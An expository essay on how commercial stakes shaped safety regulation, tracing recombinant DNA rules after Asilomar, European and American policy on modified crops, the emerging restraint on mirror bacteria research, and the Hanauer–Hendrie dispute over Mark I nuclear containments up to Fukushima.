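Because the NIH guidelines did not bind companies, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to close the gap. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have set up a national commission with authority over private as well as public laboratories, while Representative Paul Rogers wanted to extend the guidelines to everyone.

Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against the stricter proposals. Cohen was a prominent opponent and supplied the others with evidence. He and Annie Chang, his research assistant, had found that *E. coli* could use EcoRI to join DNA from different species inside a living cell. Legislators learned of the finding before it was published. Cohen argued that if this happened in nature, the laboratory version was nothing new. Critics replied that the experiment had required conditions seldom found outside a laboratory.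 In September 1977 Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill, citing new information about the risks, and none of the other bills became law.

### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

The NIH made no substantial change to the guidelines until the end of 1978. It then loosened them repeatedly. According to Walters, by about 1982 it had left what little oversight remained to local institutions.

| Date | Commerce | Safety rules |
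|---|---|---|
| 1974–1975 | Stanford applies for a patent | Moratorium; agreement at Asilomar |
| 1976 | Boyer and Swanson found Genentech | NIH guidelines |
| Late 1978 | Genentech's bacteria make insulin; Lilly signs a contract | First substantial relaxation |
| 1980 | Genentech sells shares to the public | Further relaxation |
| 1982 | Human insulin goes on sale | Few federal restrictions left |

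Sales cannot have caused the relaxation of the rules, because there were no sales until the rules had been almost fully relaxed. If money was responsible, it was through the promise of future returns.

Fredrickson and Walters attribute the relaxation mainly to evidence. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic. That year biologists also discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt most animal genes and that bacteria cannot edit out, so a natural animal gene would rarely produce anything in *E. coli*. NIH scientists also ran an experiment similar to the one that had alarmed Pollack. In a P4 laboratory, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Their results, published in 1979, showed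 that the virus was far less infectious in this form than in its natural one.

The historian Susan Wright is the best-known advocate of the other explanation. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) she follows the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain, and gives much more weight than Fredrickson does to business interests and competition between countries. Her book *Molecular Politics* examines Falmouth and two similar meetings, at Bethesda and Ascot. She objects that the experts at these meetings answered a narrower question than the public had asked. They agreed that an epidemic was very unlikely. It was less settled whether bacteria might make a laboratory worker ill or pass their new genes to hardier strains in the gut, but supporters of the research cited the meetings as proof of general safety.

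She has a point, and the discovery of introns illustrates it. Introns make natural animal genes harmless in bacteria, but Genentech's synthetic genes had no introns and were meant to work in them. The polyoma results were not entirely reassuring either. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* that some of the DNA constructs had infected mice after injection, which they considered a new route for the virus. Still, the experiment did not show that Pollack was right, though it could have.

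Academic and government scientists were complaining about the rules in the early years, and commercial pressure doesn't explain why. In 1977 Baltimore wrote to MIT's provost about research that the NIH allowed and local rules forbade, adding, "We need to be cloning now." By the start of 1979 Maxine Singer, a government scientist and one of the first to call for caution, was worried that the guidelines were not loosening fast enough. Academic biologists wanted to get on with their work, and they would probably have pressed for looser rules even if nobody had thought of selling insulin.

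After 1980 the two motives are much harder to separate, because many of the same people now had companies. Berg co-founded DNAX in 1980. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers supported proposals to turn the remaining rules into a voluntary code and abolish the advisory committee. Fredrickson and the committee's chairman chose a milder course and kept the committee. Yi judges that worries about safety had by then given way to arguments over patents and competition, and that campaigns for deregulation and private ownership had helped to loosen the guidelines.

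Several industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, but this doesn't settle whether they did so because of the evidence or because of commercial competition. One of them was Britain, where trade unions representing laboratory workers had seats on the advisory committee. If even the workers' representatives went along, the evidence must have been fairly persuasive, but governments afraid of losing an industry to one another will also move together.

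New evidence seems enough to explain why the NIH stopped requiring expensive laboratories for ordinary academic cloning. It does not seem to explain why companies never came under binding federal guidelines, even in 1977, when the risks were still uncertain and Congress was considering bills. Opposition from people who planned research or expected profits seems to explain that better.

No epidemic or cancer followed, so the original warning now looks mostly mistaken. Fredrickson refuses to judge Asilomar by that outcome, since the participants could not have known it. Walters estimates that the rules set research back by two or three years at most, a modest delay given that nobody could then measure the danger.

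### Companies that wanted rules

Grace reports that laboratories outside the NIH's control followed its guidelines voluntarily, and that companies did so more strictly than universities. Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee, although no law required it. Companies had more to lose than professors did from lawsuits or frightening headlines, and they would later need government approval for their drugs. One drawback was that the committee, which had done its early work in public, had to consider closed sessions to protect trade secrets.

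Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, provides the clearest evidence that an industry can benefit from early rules. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. Alfred Vellucci, the city's mayor and a long-standing opponent of the university, learned of it from a newspaper and held public hearings. The city council stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers and physicians, to study the issue. The board's report led to a 1977 ordinance that banned P4 work and required strict compliance with the NIH guidelines. The city's authority came from public health law, not research grants, so it could regulate a company as easily as a university.

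*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) uses company records to describe how Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, looked for an American site in 1980. An investor warned the company about Cambridge's rules, and its managers looked at neighbouring cities. Those cities had no rules, and their officials might adopt any. One executive wrote that Cambridge was better because "the battle […] has been fought".

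It then turned out that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978. Biogen negotiated a replacement instead of taking advantage of the gap. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees to pay for them. It fought only a full annual permit review, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building and feared that "the rug could be pulled out". The council passed the new ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

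In early 1981 another company, the Genetics Institute, proposed a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA ordinance. About this proposal, 200 residents came to a meeting, where one alderman asked how they were supposed to feel about something that had frightened scientists themselves five years before. The city seemed ready to ban the work, so the company went to Boston, met more opposition, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

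By then money was influencing the politicians too. Factories had been leaving Cambridge for decades, and a new state law limited property taxes. Before a vote on the Genetics Institute's site, Vellucci privately told the company's chief executive, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company there. Nobody came to object when Biogen asked to build a pilot plant that would grow bacteria at 100 times the permitted scale. A few weeks later, in June 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen's president took samples from the sewers himself, but the plant still opened the next year.

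A laboratory could cost four times as much as an office of the same size and was hard to convert to anything else. Banks therefore wanted assurance that neighbours could not shut it down, and they began asking the city for proof that a company had its permits. A business about to sink money into a building may thus welcome even a strict rule, as long as the rule stays the same. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had regulations on recombinant DNA, and an industry association had encouraged many of them to copy Cambridge.

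The rules were not the main attraction, however. Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, so the company might have come to Cambridge without the rules. The industry grew just as vigorously in California, where historians have found companies choosing towns with lenient rules or none. The Berkeley company Cetus, for example, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. Scheffler acknowledged in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* that economic theory offers little support for the idea that regulation anchors an industry. The companies around Boston had also helped to write the rules they were accepting, and compliance had become fairly cheap by then.

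Berg drew a firmer lesson in a 2008 essay in *Nature*, arguing that scientists in publicly funded institutions should agree with the wider public as early as possible on how to regulate a new technology, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate the field. The failure of the bills in Congress supports his argument. But the scientists at Asilomar did not reach such an agreement with the public. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent the meeting an open letter saying that nobody should make such decisions without public participation, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

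Cambridge came much closer to what Berg recommended. Its residents had studied the risks and settled on rules three years before the first biotechnology company applied, so the city already knew what to ask of Biogen. Somerville had to begin its debate while a company was waiting for an answer, and it lost the company.

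## Warnings with and without profits at stake: modified crops and mirror bacteria

By 1982 the NIH had dropped most of its restrictions on recombinant DNA, and companies were starting to use the method on plants. They began selling modified crops on a large scale in 1996. American farmers adopted them quickly, while European governments soon stopped approving new ones. Mirror bacteria are a more recent worry from the same science, and none have been sold because nobody has made one.

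### What critics feared from modified crops

Most early modified crops had one of two new traits. Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt maize and cotton carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that poisons certain caterpillars.

The main health warning was that a new gene might introduce an allergen or a toxin. The seed company Pioneer had already transferred an allergen once, when it put a Brazil nut protein into soybeans to improve animal feed. In 1996, researchers in Nebraska reported that antibodies from eight of nine people with nut allergies reacted to the protein. Pioneer abandoned the beans before selling any. Critics also worried that genes for antibiotic resistance, which developers used as markers, might pass to bacteria in the gut.

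The environmental warnings were about harm to insects that aren't pests, the spread of new genes to wild plants, and resistance. If a whole region grows Bt maize, any caterpillar that can survive it has a large advantage. The US Environmental Protection Agency therefore required farmers to plant part of their land, usually 20% in the main maize states, with ordinary maize as a refuge. If one gene copy in a thousand gives resistance and a caterpillar needs two copies to survive, about one caterpillar in a million (0.001²) will survive. Without a refuge, the survivors mate with each other and all their young are resistant. A refuge supplies many ordinary insects, so a survivor will almost certainly mate with one of them, and their young, which have one copy each, die on the Bt plants. Seed companies had good reason to accept this rule, since resistance would have ruined their product.

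### Rapid planting in the United States

In 1992, before any American company had sold a genetically modified food, the Food and Drug Administration decided to treat most such foods like any other food and to leave safety consultations voluntary. Linda Kahl, who worked at the agency, had warned in a memo that its technical experts thought genetic engineering and ordinary breeding carried different risks. Announcing the policy, Vice President Dan Quayle forecast that biotechnology would grow from a $4 billion industry to at least $50 billion by 2000 if the country resisted unnecessary regulation. Promised returns were therefore part of the public case for light regulation four years before the large harvests.

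American farmers planted about 4 million acres of modified crops in 1996, 51 million in 1998 and 75 million in 2000, according to ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes the crops and gets some of its money from seed companies. By 2000, modified varieties made up 54% of American soybeans, 61% of cotton and 25% of maize, according to the Department of Agriculture.

American regulators still heeded some warnings after that. In 2000 campaigners found taco shells containing StarLink, a Bt maize that the government had approved only for animals because it might cause allergies. Food companies recalled hundreds of products and the maker withdrew the seed. The Centers for Disease Control then tested people who had reported reactions and found no sign that the maize had caused them. So a big industry could still give up one variety, as long as the warning didn't affect its other products.

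### The European halt

The European Union had approved 18 modified organisms for sale by October 1998, then approved no more for over five years. No law required this halt. A new crop needed the support of enough member states, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. The EU passed those rules in 2003 and ended the halt in May 2004 by allowing imports of a Bt sweetcorn. In 2006, after a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina, a World Trade Organization panel found that the halt had caused undue delay, but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

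Food scares, the usual explanation for the difference between the continents, can hardly account for all of it. In March 1996 British ministers, who had insisted for years that beef was safe, admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. The first Roundup Ready soybeans reached European ports that autumn, when people were not going to believe an official who vouched for a new food. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering. News from Britain may have frightened them, but Austria did not find a case of mad cow disease in its own herds until 2001.

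The law also differed. American agencies regulated the finished product, whereas a European directive of 1990 required special approval for anything made by genetic modification, so opponents could block approvals in a vote. This difference explains how the halt was possible better than it explains why governments wanted it, since 18 products had already been approved under the same directive. The political scientist David Vogel has shown that American rules on health and environmental risks were often stricter than European ones until about 1990, so Europe's caution was not a long-standing habit.

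The economists José Falck-Zepeda, Greg Traxler and Robert Nelson estimated that Bt cotton created $240 million of economic gains in 1996. American farmers received 59% of this, Monsanto 21% and the company that supplied the seed 5%. American consumers got 9%, or about eight cents each. European shoppers gained no more from modified soybeans, and European farmers grew few soybeans, modified or not.

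American shoppers also gained almost nothing, yet did not revolt, so consumer benefit alone can't explain the contrast. But the beans came without labels, and in surveys from the early 2000s only about a quarter of Americans thought they had ever eaten modified food. The United States also had hundreds of thousands of farmers who were earning more from the crops and would have fought a halt. In Europe, companies such as Zeneca and Novartis hoped for profits, but few farmers already depended on the crops. The promised profits did little to counter public fear because hardly any voters shared in them.

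Europeans' treatment of other products from genetic engineering supports this reading.

| Product | Gain to European users | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human insulin from bacteria | A reliable supply for diabetics | Wide acceptance |
| Tomato purée from modified tomatoes (Britain, 1996) | A lower price, on a clearly labelled can | Sold well until supermarkets dropped it in 1999 |
| Modified soya in processed food | None that a shopper could see | Supermarkets removed it |
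| Modified soya in animal feed | Cheap feed for livestock farmers | Imports continue, at millions of tonnes a year |

The purée is hard to fit into any simple account. As expected, shoppers who could see the benefit bought it, but its low price did not protect it once the wider controversy reached the supermarkets. Animal feed fits better, because a ban would have cost European livestock farmers heavily and meat from animals raised on modified soya needs no label.

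### Whether the warnings were right

Reviewers have since found little support for the fears about health. The European Commission summarized 130 research projects in 2010 and concluded that modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than the products of conventional breeding. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed more than 900 studies for its 2016 report, *Genetically Engineered Crops*. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten the crops for 20 years, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not, and found no pattern that the crops would explain. This comparison could miss a small or slow effect, but a large one should have shown up.

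Critics were right about one environmental danger. Weeds that survive glyphosate spread across American farmland, and the committee called them a major agricultural problem. The United States did too little about them. Farmers relied on a single weedkiller year after year, and no agency required a measure against resistant weeds comparable to the Bt refuges. Europe's halt, by contrast, responded most strongly to a health danger that nobody has since been able to find.

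European governments are now relaxing the law for newer methods such as gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding any from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that edited plants fall under the rules on modified organisms. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to exempt plants with a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced. Plants edited for the two traits that started the dispute, tolerating weedkillers and making known insecticides, would stay under the old rules. The new rules would apply only two years after they enter into force, and the 2018 ruling stands until then.

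### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* explains that evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps and would have to flip every molecule at once. A laboratory might be able to, and Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that this is 10 to 30 years away.

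The most likely route to a mirror bacterium combines two lines of research. Biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary living cell from synthetic components, which nobody has yet managed, and chemists are learning to make mirror versions of larger and larger molecules. Someone with a method for building the cell and a full set of mirror parts could make a mirror bacterium.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explain why that could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise invaders by the shape of their molecules, and a receptor that fits one form may not fit its reflection. To make antibodies, the body usually has to cut an invader's proteins into pieces, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist the cutting. The immune system clears the ordinary bacteria that constantly get through tiny breaks in the skin and gut, but mirror bacteria might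 multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less food, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness, but *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so its mirror version could too.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doesn't accept this. He told BBC Science Focus for *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness. He expects mirror organisms to be less dangerous than drug-resistant germs. His point about antibiotics is a good one for hospital patients, but doctors can't treat forests and oceans, where Adamala and her colleagues expect countermeasures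 to fail. The dispute over immunity is easier to settle because researchers can test mirror molecules without creating a living organism.

### A warning from people who had wanted to build them

The article appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with 38 authors, most of whom say they began as sceptics. Some had been working towards mirror life. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that they included recipients of a $3 million grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded for this work in 2019. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, at first thought mirror germs could not infect people, according to the essay *Biological risk from the mirror world*, but he later signed the warning.

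The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked that nobody do research aimed at making them, that funders refuse to pay for such research, and that governments consider controls on the last steps toward a living cell, such as building a complete mirror genome. They wanted no new limits on mirror molecules in general, which resist breakdown in the body and may be useful in longer-lasting drugs.

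The response was quick. Kate Adamala, the article's first author, had already stopped her work on mirror cells, ZME Science reported. At a 2025 conference, fifty years after Asilomar, nobody argued that the benefits of mirror life outweighed its risks, according to an account in *Science* quoted in slides for the National Academies. More than 150 experts discussed the danger at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. Several American funders have said they will not support creating mirror life. Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

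UNESCO's bioethics committee then recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for international guardrails well before mirror organisms become possible. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that the British government committed to work on the risk, and that an American non-profit and a Chinese arms control association jointly stated that nobody should ever create mirror life.

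These endorsements are less independent than they look. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the *Science* article, helped to organise the Paris meeting and paid for *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop. It also supplies the secretariat for the Mirror Life Policy Working Group, an international group at the Carnegie Endowment. Without the fund's work, far fewer officials would have heard of mirror bacteria.

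The warning has clearly reached the third of the five steps, voluntary restraint. Nobody is known to be trying to make a mirror bacterium. It has partly reached the fourth, because a funder's refusal binds anyone who needs that funder's money, but in July 2026 BBC Science Focus described a treaty ban and legal limits on selling mirror DNA as ideas still under consideration. A few researchers have also taken the fifth step by halting projects, though they gave up an early and distant goal. Biologists in the 1970s had binding federal guidelines within two years of their moratorium letter, but they had more reason to hurry because any good laboratory could already do the experiments they were restricting.

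### Does the lack of revenue explain the restraint?

Mirror bacteria generated no revenue before 2024 either. Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, yet public funders in the United States, Europe and China later paid for research towards it, some of it as recently as 2019. Something other than revenue must therefore explain the change. The obvious candidates are scientific progress, which made the organisms seem achievable, and a detailed analysis of the danger by specialists in immunity and ecology, whom the researchers trying to build the organisms had not previously consulted.

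The field's small size helped. James Smith, who directs the Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate making mirror life would cost $500 million to $1 billion. The American grants of 2019 came to less than $4 million, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. Closing that gap of more than a hundredfold would take large backers, and a handful of funders can agree to refuse. Funders could not have stopped modified crops this way in 1999, because American farmers already had the seed.

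Society would also lose very little by giving up mirror bacteria. Their best-known use would be making mirror drugs, but chemists can already make such molecules in other ways. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the J. Craig Venter Institute, describes interest in the organisms as "currently academic". Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the article, told BBC Science Focus that mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous". A research director who approves a mirror bacterium is also as exposed to it as anyone else, unlike the chemical company director who lives far from the plant.

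Nobody sells mirror bacteria and hardly anybody hopes to, so it is hard to tell whether the absence of revenue or the low expected benefit shaped the response to warnings about them. The two can be separated in the case of the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and each is made of more than 50 proteins folded together with RNA. Nobody has made a mirror one, so it has no sales, but it would simplify the manufacture of mirror drugs. It would also remove one of the hardest obstacles to making a mirror cell.

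Agreement is much weaker on this question. Some scientists want to stop before the ribosome, while others consider it a useful tool that is far from being alive. *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Chinese scientist leading the field doesn't want to stop. At a 2025 workshop on the risks, 27% of those polled supported a prohibition, 31% opposed one and 42% were unsure (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025, *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*). The organisers of a summit planned for September 2026 in Singapore hoped to build a consensus for banning the mirror ribosome before AI makes it feasible, according to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*.

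So expected usefulness seems to weaken restraint even before there is any revenue, although part of the disagreement is about danger, since a ribosome on its own can't infect anyone. Commercial hopes don't always weaken restraint, however. Oehm co-founded SynX Therapeutics, which works on mirror proteins, and has an obvious interest in a rule that bans mirror bacteria but allows mirror molecules. He nevertheless wants regulators to draw the line well short of a living cell, and warns that research is already eroding some of the possible limits.

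## How money already spent resists a warning: nuclear power

American utilities had ordered well over a hundred reactors by 1972, whereas hardly anyone had invested in mirror bacteria when biologists warned against making them. That year, a government safety expert wrote a note proposing that the government stop approving a common type of reactor building. A colleague replied in another note that the idea was attractive but might end the industry. The government went on approving the buildings. The two notes are unusually direct evidence of how money already invested can affect safety decisions.

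### The accident study and the liability cap

Companies considering building reactors in the 1950s wanted to know what an accident might cost them. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Brookhaven National Laboratory for an estimate. The laboratory's report of March 1957, usually called WASH-740, described a hypothetical accident at a reactor 30 miles from a large city. The reactor was about a sixth as powerful as those that utilities were building by the 1970s. In the worst case, 3,400 people would die, 43,000 would be injured and property damage would reach $7 billion. The experts the laboratory consulted thought the yearly chance of a major release from any one reactor was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

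Private insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant, and manufacturers told Congress that they would not risk their companies on liability above that amount. Congress responded in September 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required a reactor's owner to buy the private insurance, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped total liability at $560 million. That amount would have covered about 8% of the property damage from the worst accident in the study.

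On average, the uncovered risk was small. Even with the most pessimistic probability,

expected loss above the cap = ($7 billion − $560 million) × 1/100,000 ≈ $64,000 per reactor per year

A utility could have paid that easily, but it could not have survived a single claim for $7 billion. The companies evidently believed the warning, at least as it applied to their own finances. Congress removed their reason to worry without changing the reactors. The same act did help safety by giving a permanent legal basis to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, and by requiring public hearings on licence applications.

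Little money had gone into civilian reactors by 1957, so the Price-Anderson Act is an example of the influence of promised returns rather than of money already spent. Congress has renewed the act several times, most recently in 2024 for forty years. Reactor owners are now responsible for nearly all of the accident liability coverage, which has grown to about $16 billion.

### Reactors sold at a loss

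Limiting liability did not by itself bring in customers. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes utility executives as cautious, with cheaper and better-tested ways to make electricity. In 1963, after two years without selling a reactor, General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million, or about $128 per kilowatt, and expected to lose money. Westinghouse copied the offer, and over the next three years the two firms sold twelve such "turnkey" plants, which the buyer had only to turn a key to start. The firms lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

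Both firms stopped making fixed-price offers in 1966, but orders kept rising. Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when reactors made up almost half of the generating capacity they bought.

These utilities were relying on promised returns, but the turnkey prices made those returns look proven. General Electric had priced Oyster Creek below what a reactor cost. Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the largest power companies, told Congress at the time that the price rested on extrapolation. Oyster Creek did not begin commercial operation until 1969, and by then the Atomic Energy Commission had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants. Manufacturers were selling 1,000-megawatt reactors before anyone had run one much larger than 200 megawatts.

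The commission's legal position was that nuclear power had not yet proved itself. It could issue commercial licences only after finding that reactors had "practical value", and it thought such a finding would need years of operating experience. Until Congress changed the law in December 1970, the commission licensed these huge plants as research facilities, which also suited the utilities because it spared them an antitrust review. The utilities did, however, have a long record of selling electricity. Demand had grown by about 7% a year since early in the century, doubling roughly every ten years, and they assumed this growth would continue.

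The safety staff grew much more slowly than its workload. The commission had 339 regulatory employees in 1964 and 540 in 1971, out of about 7,000. Its chairman estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent a sixth of their time on regulation. By the time the staff had studied the big new designs closely, utilities were already building them.

### A pool of water in place of a larger building

A containment is the sealed structure around a reactor, designed to hold in radioactive material if a pipe bursts. Water in a reactor is hot and under pressure, so a large break releases a great deal of steam within seconds. A "dry" containment is a building large and strong enough to hold that steam. A typical one encloses about 60,000 cubic metres, according to the physicists Beyea and von Hippel in *Containment of a reactor meltdown* (1982).

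General Electric used a smaller building and a method called pressure suppression. The reactor sits in a chamber called the drywell. If a pipe there breaks, steam rushes through ducts into a second chamber, partly full of water, and condenses as it bubbles through. In the company's first version, the Mark I, the second chamber is a doughnut-shaped steel vessel. Condensed steam takes up very little room, so the two chambers together can have an eighth of the free space of a dry containment. Westinghouse sold a similar system in which the steam flows over ice.

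On September 20, 1972, Stephen Hanauer, a senior member of the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff, sent colleagues a memo on these designs, *Pressure-Suppression Containments* (1972), with a covering note that called it "an idea to kick around". He thought the designs had some safety advantages but greater disadvantages.

Hanauer's main worry was that steam might bypass the water. Valves between the chambers must sometimes open to even out the pressure, and if one sticks open, uncondensed steam can flow through it and burst a building that is too small to hold it. At the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, five of these valves had recently stuck partly open. The owners had already fitted them with extra position indicators because regulators were concerned, but these had failed to show the problem.

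A second worry was hydrogen, which forms when overheated fuel cladding reacts with steam. Water does not condense hydrogen, and at a given temperature

pressure added by a gas ∝ amount of gas / volume

so the same amount of hydrogen adds eight times as much pressure in a building with an eighth of the space. It also reaches an explosive concentration sooner, which is why operators filled the smallest containments with nitrogen. Hanauer added that the staff had just re-examined General Electric's ten-year-old test results and decided that both the company and the regulators had misread them. He wasn't even sure that the smaller buildings saved money once all the costs were counted.

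He recommended that the commission discourage pressure suppression and reject it in construction permit applications filed after a certain date, perhaps two years away. Plants that already had permits could have kept them.

### Hendrie's reply

Joseph Hendrie, the deputy director for technical review, answered five days later in a note to the head of licensing. Hendrie (1972) called the proposal attractive in some ways and praised the "brute simplicity" of dry containments. But he wrote that everyone in the field, including the regulators and their advisory committee, had accepted pressure suppression, and that reversing this "hallowed policy" at that time "could well be the end of nuclear power". He said a reversal would cast doubt on licensed plants, might make others under review impossible to license, and would cause more turmoil than he could stand thinking about. The commission did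 not adopt Hanauer's policy.

Hanauer had proposed a rule for future plants, but Hendrie was worried about existing ones. Even if a regulator exempted existing plants from the rule, the reasons for it would still apply to them. Anyone living near a licensed plant would have asked why a design considered too risky for new plants was acceptable in theirs. Money already spent on plants can therefore block a new rule, even one that imposes no direct cost on their owners.

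Beyea and von Hippel cite Hendrie's note in arguing that once companies had invested tens of billions of dollars, safety officials were unwilling to question the basic design of the plants. The note supports them, but it also mentions designs still under review, where much of what the manufacturers stood to lose was future sales. Hendrie was also defending the regulators' own past decisions. The regulators had no money in the plants, but because they had approved the design repeatedly, they had a stake in its being safe.

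He may also have thought the danger too small to justify the upheaval. In 1966 an advisory committee considered whether containments should be able to survive a complete meltdown. It recommended only "a small-scale, tempered effort" on the problem because it trusted emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown. Someone who shared that trust could admit that dry containments were better and still see no urgent need for them. But the note doesn't estimate the risk. In it he weighs a modest technical advantage against the survival of an industry, a comparison that will nearly always favour the industry.

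The exchange stayed secret for almost six years. By then Hendrie was chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's safety work in 1975. He released his note in June 1978, after pressure from Congress and a lawsuit by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear safety. He had rejected the proposal partly to avoid damaging the industry, but the publication of his reasons also damaged it. In *Are Nuclear Plants Safe?*, Representative George Miller (1978) told the House that a lack of confidence in the regulator was one reason for Congress's declining support for nuclear power.

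A Senate hearing on the notes was delayed until February 1980, first because Hendrie had a broken jaw and then because of the accident at Three Mile Island. Hendrie answered further questions in writing that April, and later told Senator Robert Stafford that he believed these answers had dealt with the senator's concerns. In an August letter to another senator, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) placed on public file, Hendrie defended other internal notes he had written from 1972 to 1974. He wrote that they were often cryptic, sometimes attempted "wry humor", and were meant for people who knew the background. That is a reasonable defence of the line about turmoil, but it does less to explain his forecast that the policy could end nuclear power, which reads as a serious reason.

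### Repairs instead of a ban

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission formally replied to Hanauer in *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments*, a staff report that described work on his concerns. Much of that work was real. During tests in 1974, engineers found that air and steam rushing into the pool would push on the Mark I's steel ring with forces that its designers had not explicitly allowed for. According to a letter to Senator Muriel Humphrey from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1978), the plants' owners then formed a group, hired General Electric as its technical lead, and agreed to restore the original safety margins by about 1980.

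Until then the plants did not comply with the regulations. The staff decided that a plant could keep running if the weakest part of its containment could bear at least twice the most probable load. In February 1978 they granted every operating Mark I plant an exemption. Some owners had to strengthen parts or change how they ran the plant to meet even that standard. The staff regarded the exemptions as an administrative matter and did not discuss them with the commissioners beforehand.

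The regulators did act in this case, but the money already spent on the plants limited what they would consider. They required repairs that owners could make while the plants kept running and bringing in revenue, and they temporarily relaxed the standard for plants that fell short. If a company had applied to build a new plant that lacked the same safety margin, the staff could have told it to redraw the plans.

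The containment's small volume remained a problem because no repair could enlarge it. In *The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Containment Performance Improvement Program*, a paper from about 1990, Beckner, Mitchell and colleagues explain that the staff examined the Mark I first because it was considered the containment most likely to fail in a severe accident. In 1989 the staff recommended strong vent pipes so that operators could release pressure before the containment failed. Many plants would otherwise have vented through sheet-metal ducts that could burst and fill the reactor building with steam.

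Owners installed the pipes either voluntarily or under the "backfit rule", which generally requires the regulator to show that a change to an existing plant would improve safety substantially and by enough to justify the cost. The rule protects owners from endless revisions, but it also makes the advantage of sunk capital part of the law, because a safety feature that would be a routine requirement in a new plant has to pass an economic test in an old one.

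### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off almost all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. According to Good Morning America's *Fukushima* (2011), five of the plant's six reactors had Mark I containments, a design that three General Electric engineers had resigned to protest 35 years earlier. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. Their containments leaked, and hydrogen exploded in the surrounding buildings. Scientific American's *How Safe Are U.S. Nuclear Reactors?* reported that the hydrogen may have escaped through gaps that the pressure opened around bolts.

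Newspapers soon recalled the warnings. A *New York Times* article excerpted in SEJ's *Reactor Design in Japan Has Long Been Questioned* traced them back to 1972. GE's *Mark I Containment Facts and The New York Times* (2011) accused the newspaper of distorting the facts and denied that the containment was weak.

The accident supports Hanauer's point about small buildings and hydrogen, but it doesn't show that his policy would have prevented the disaster. The Japanese owner had begun building all five Mark I units before Hanauer's cut-off date could have taken effect, and Hanauer had not asked for changes to plants already under way. A dry containment might not have survived either. Beyea and von Hippel calculated that 300 tonnes of steam would add about ten atmospheres of pressure even in a large building, and a reactor left without cooling can boil off hundreds of tonnes a day. A larger building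 would still have given the operators more time.

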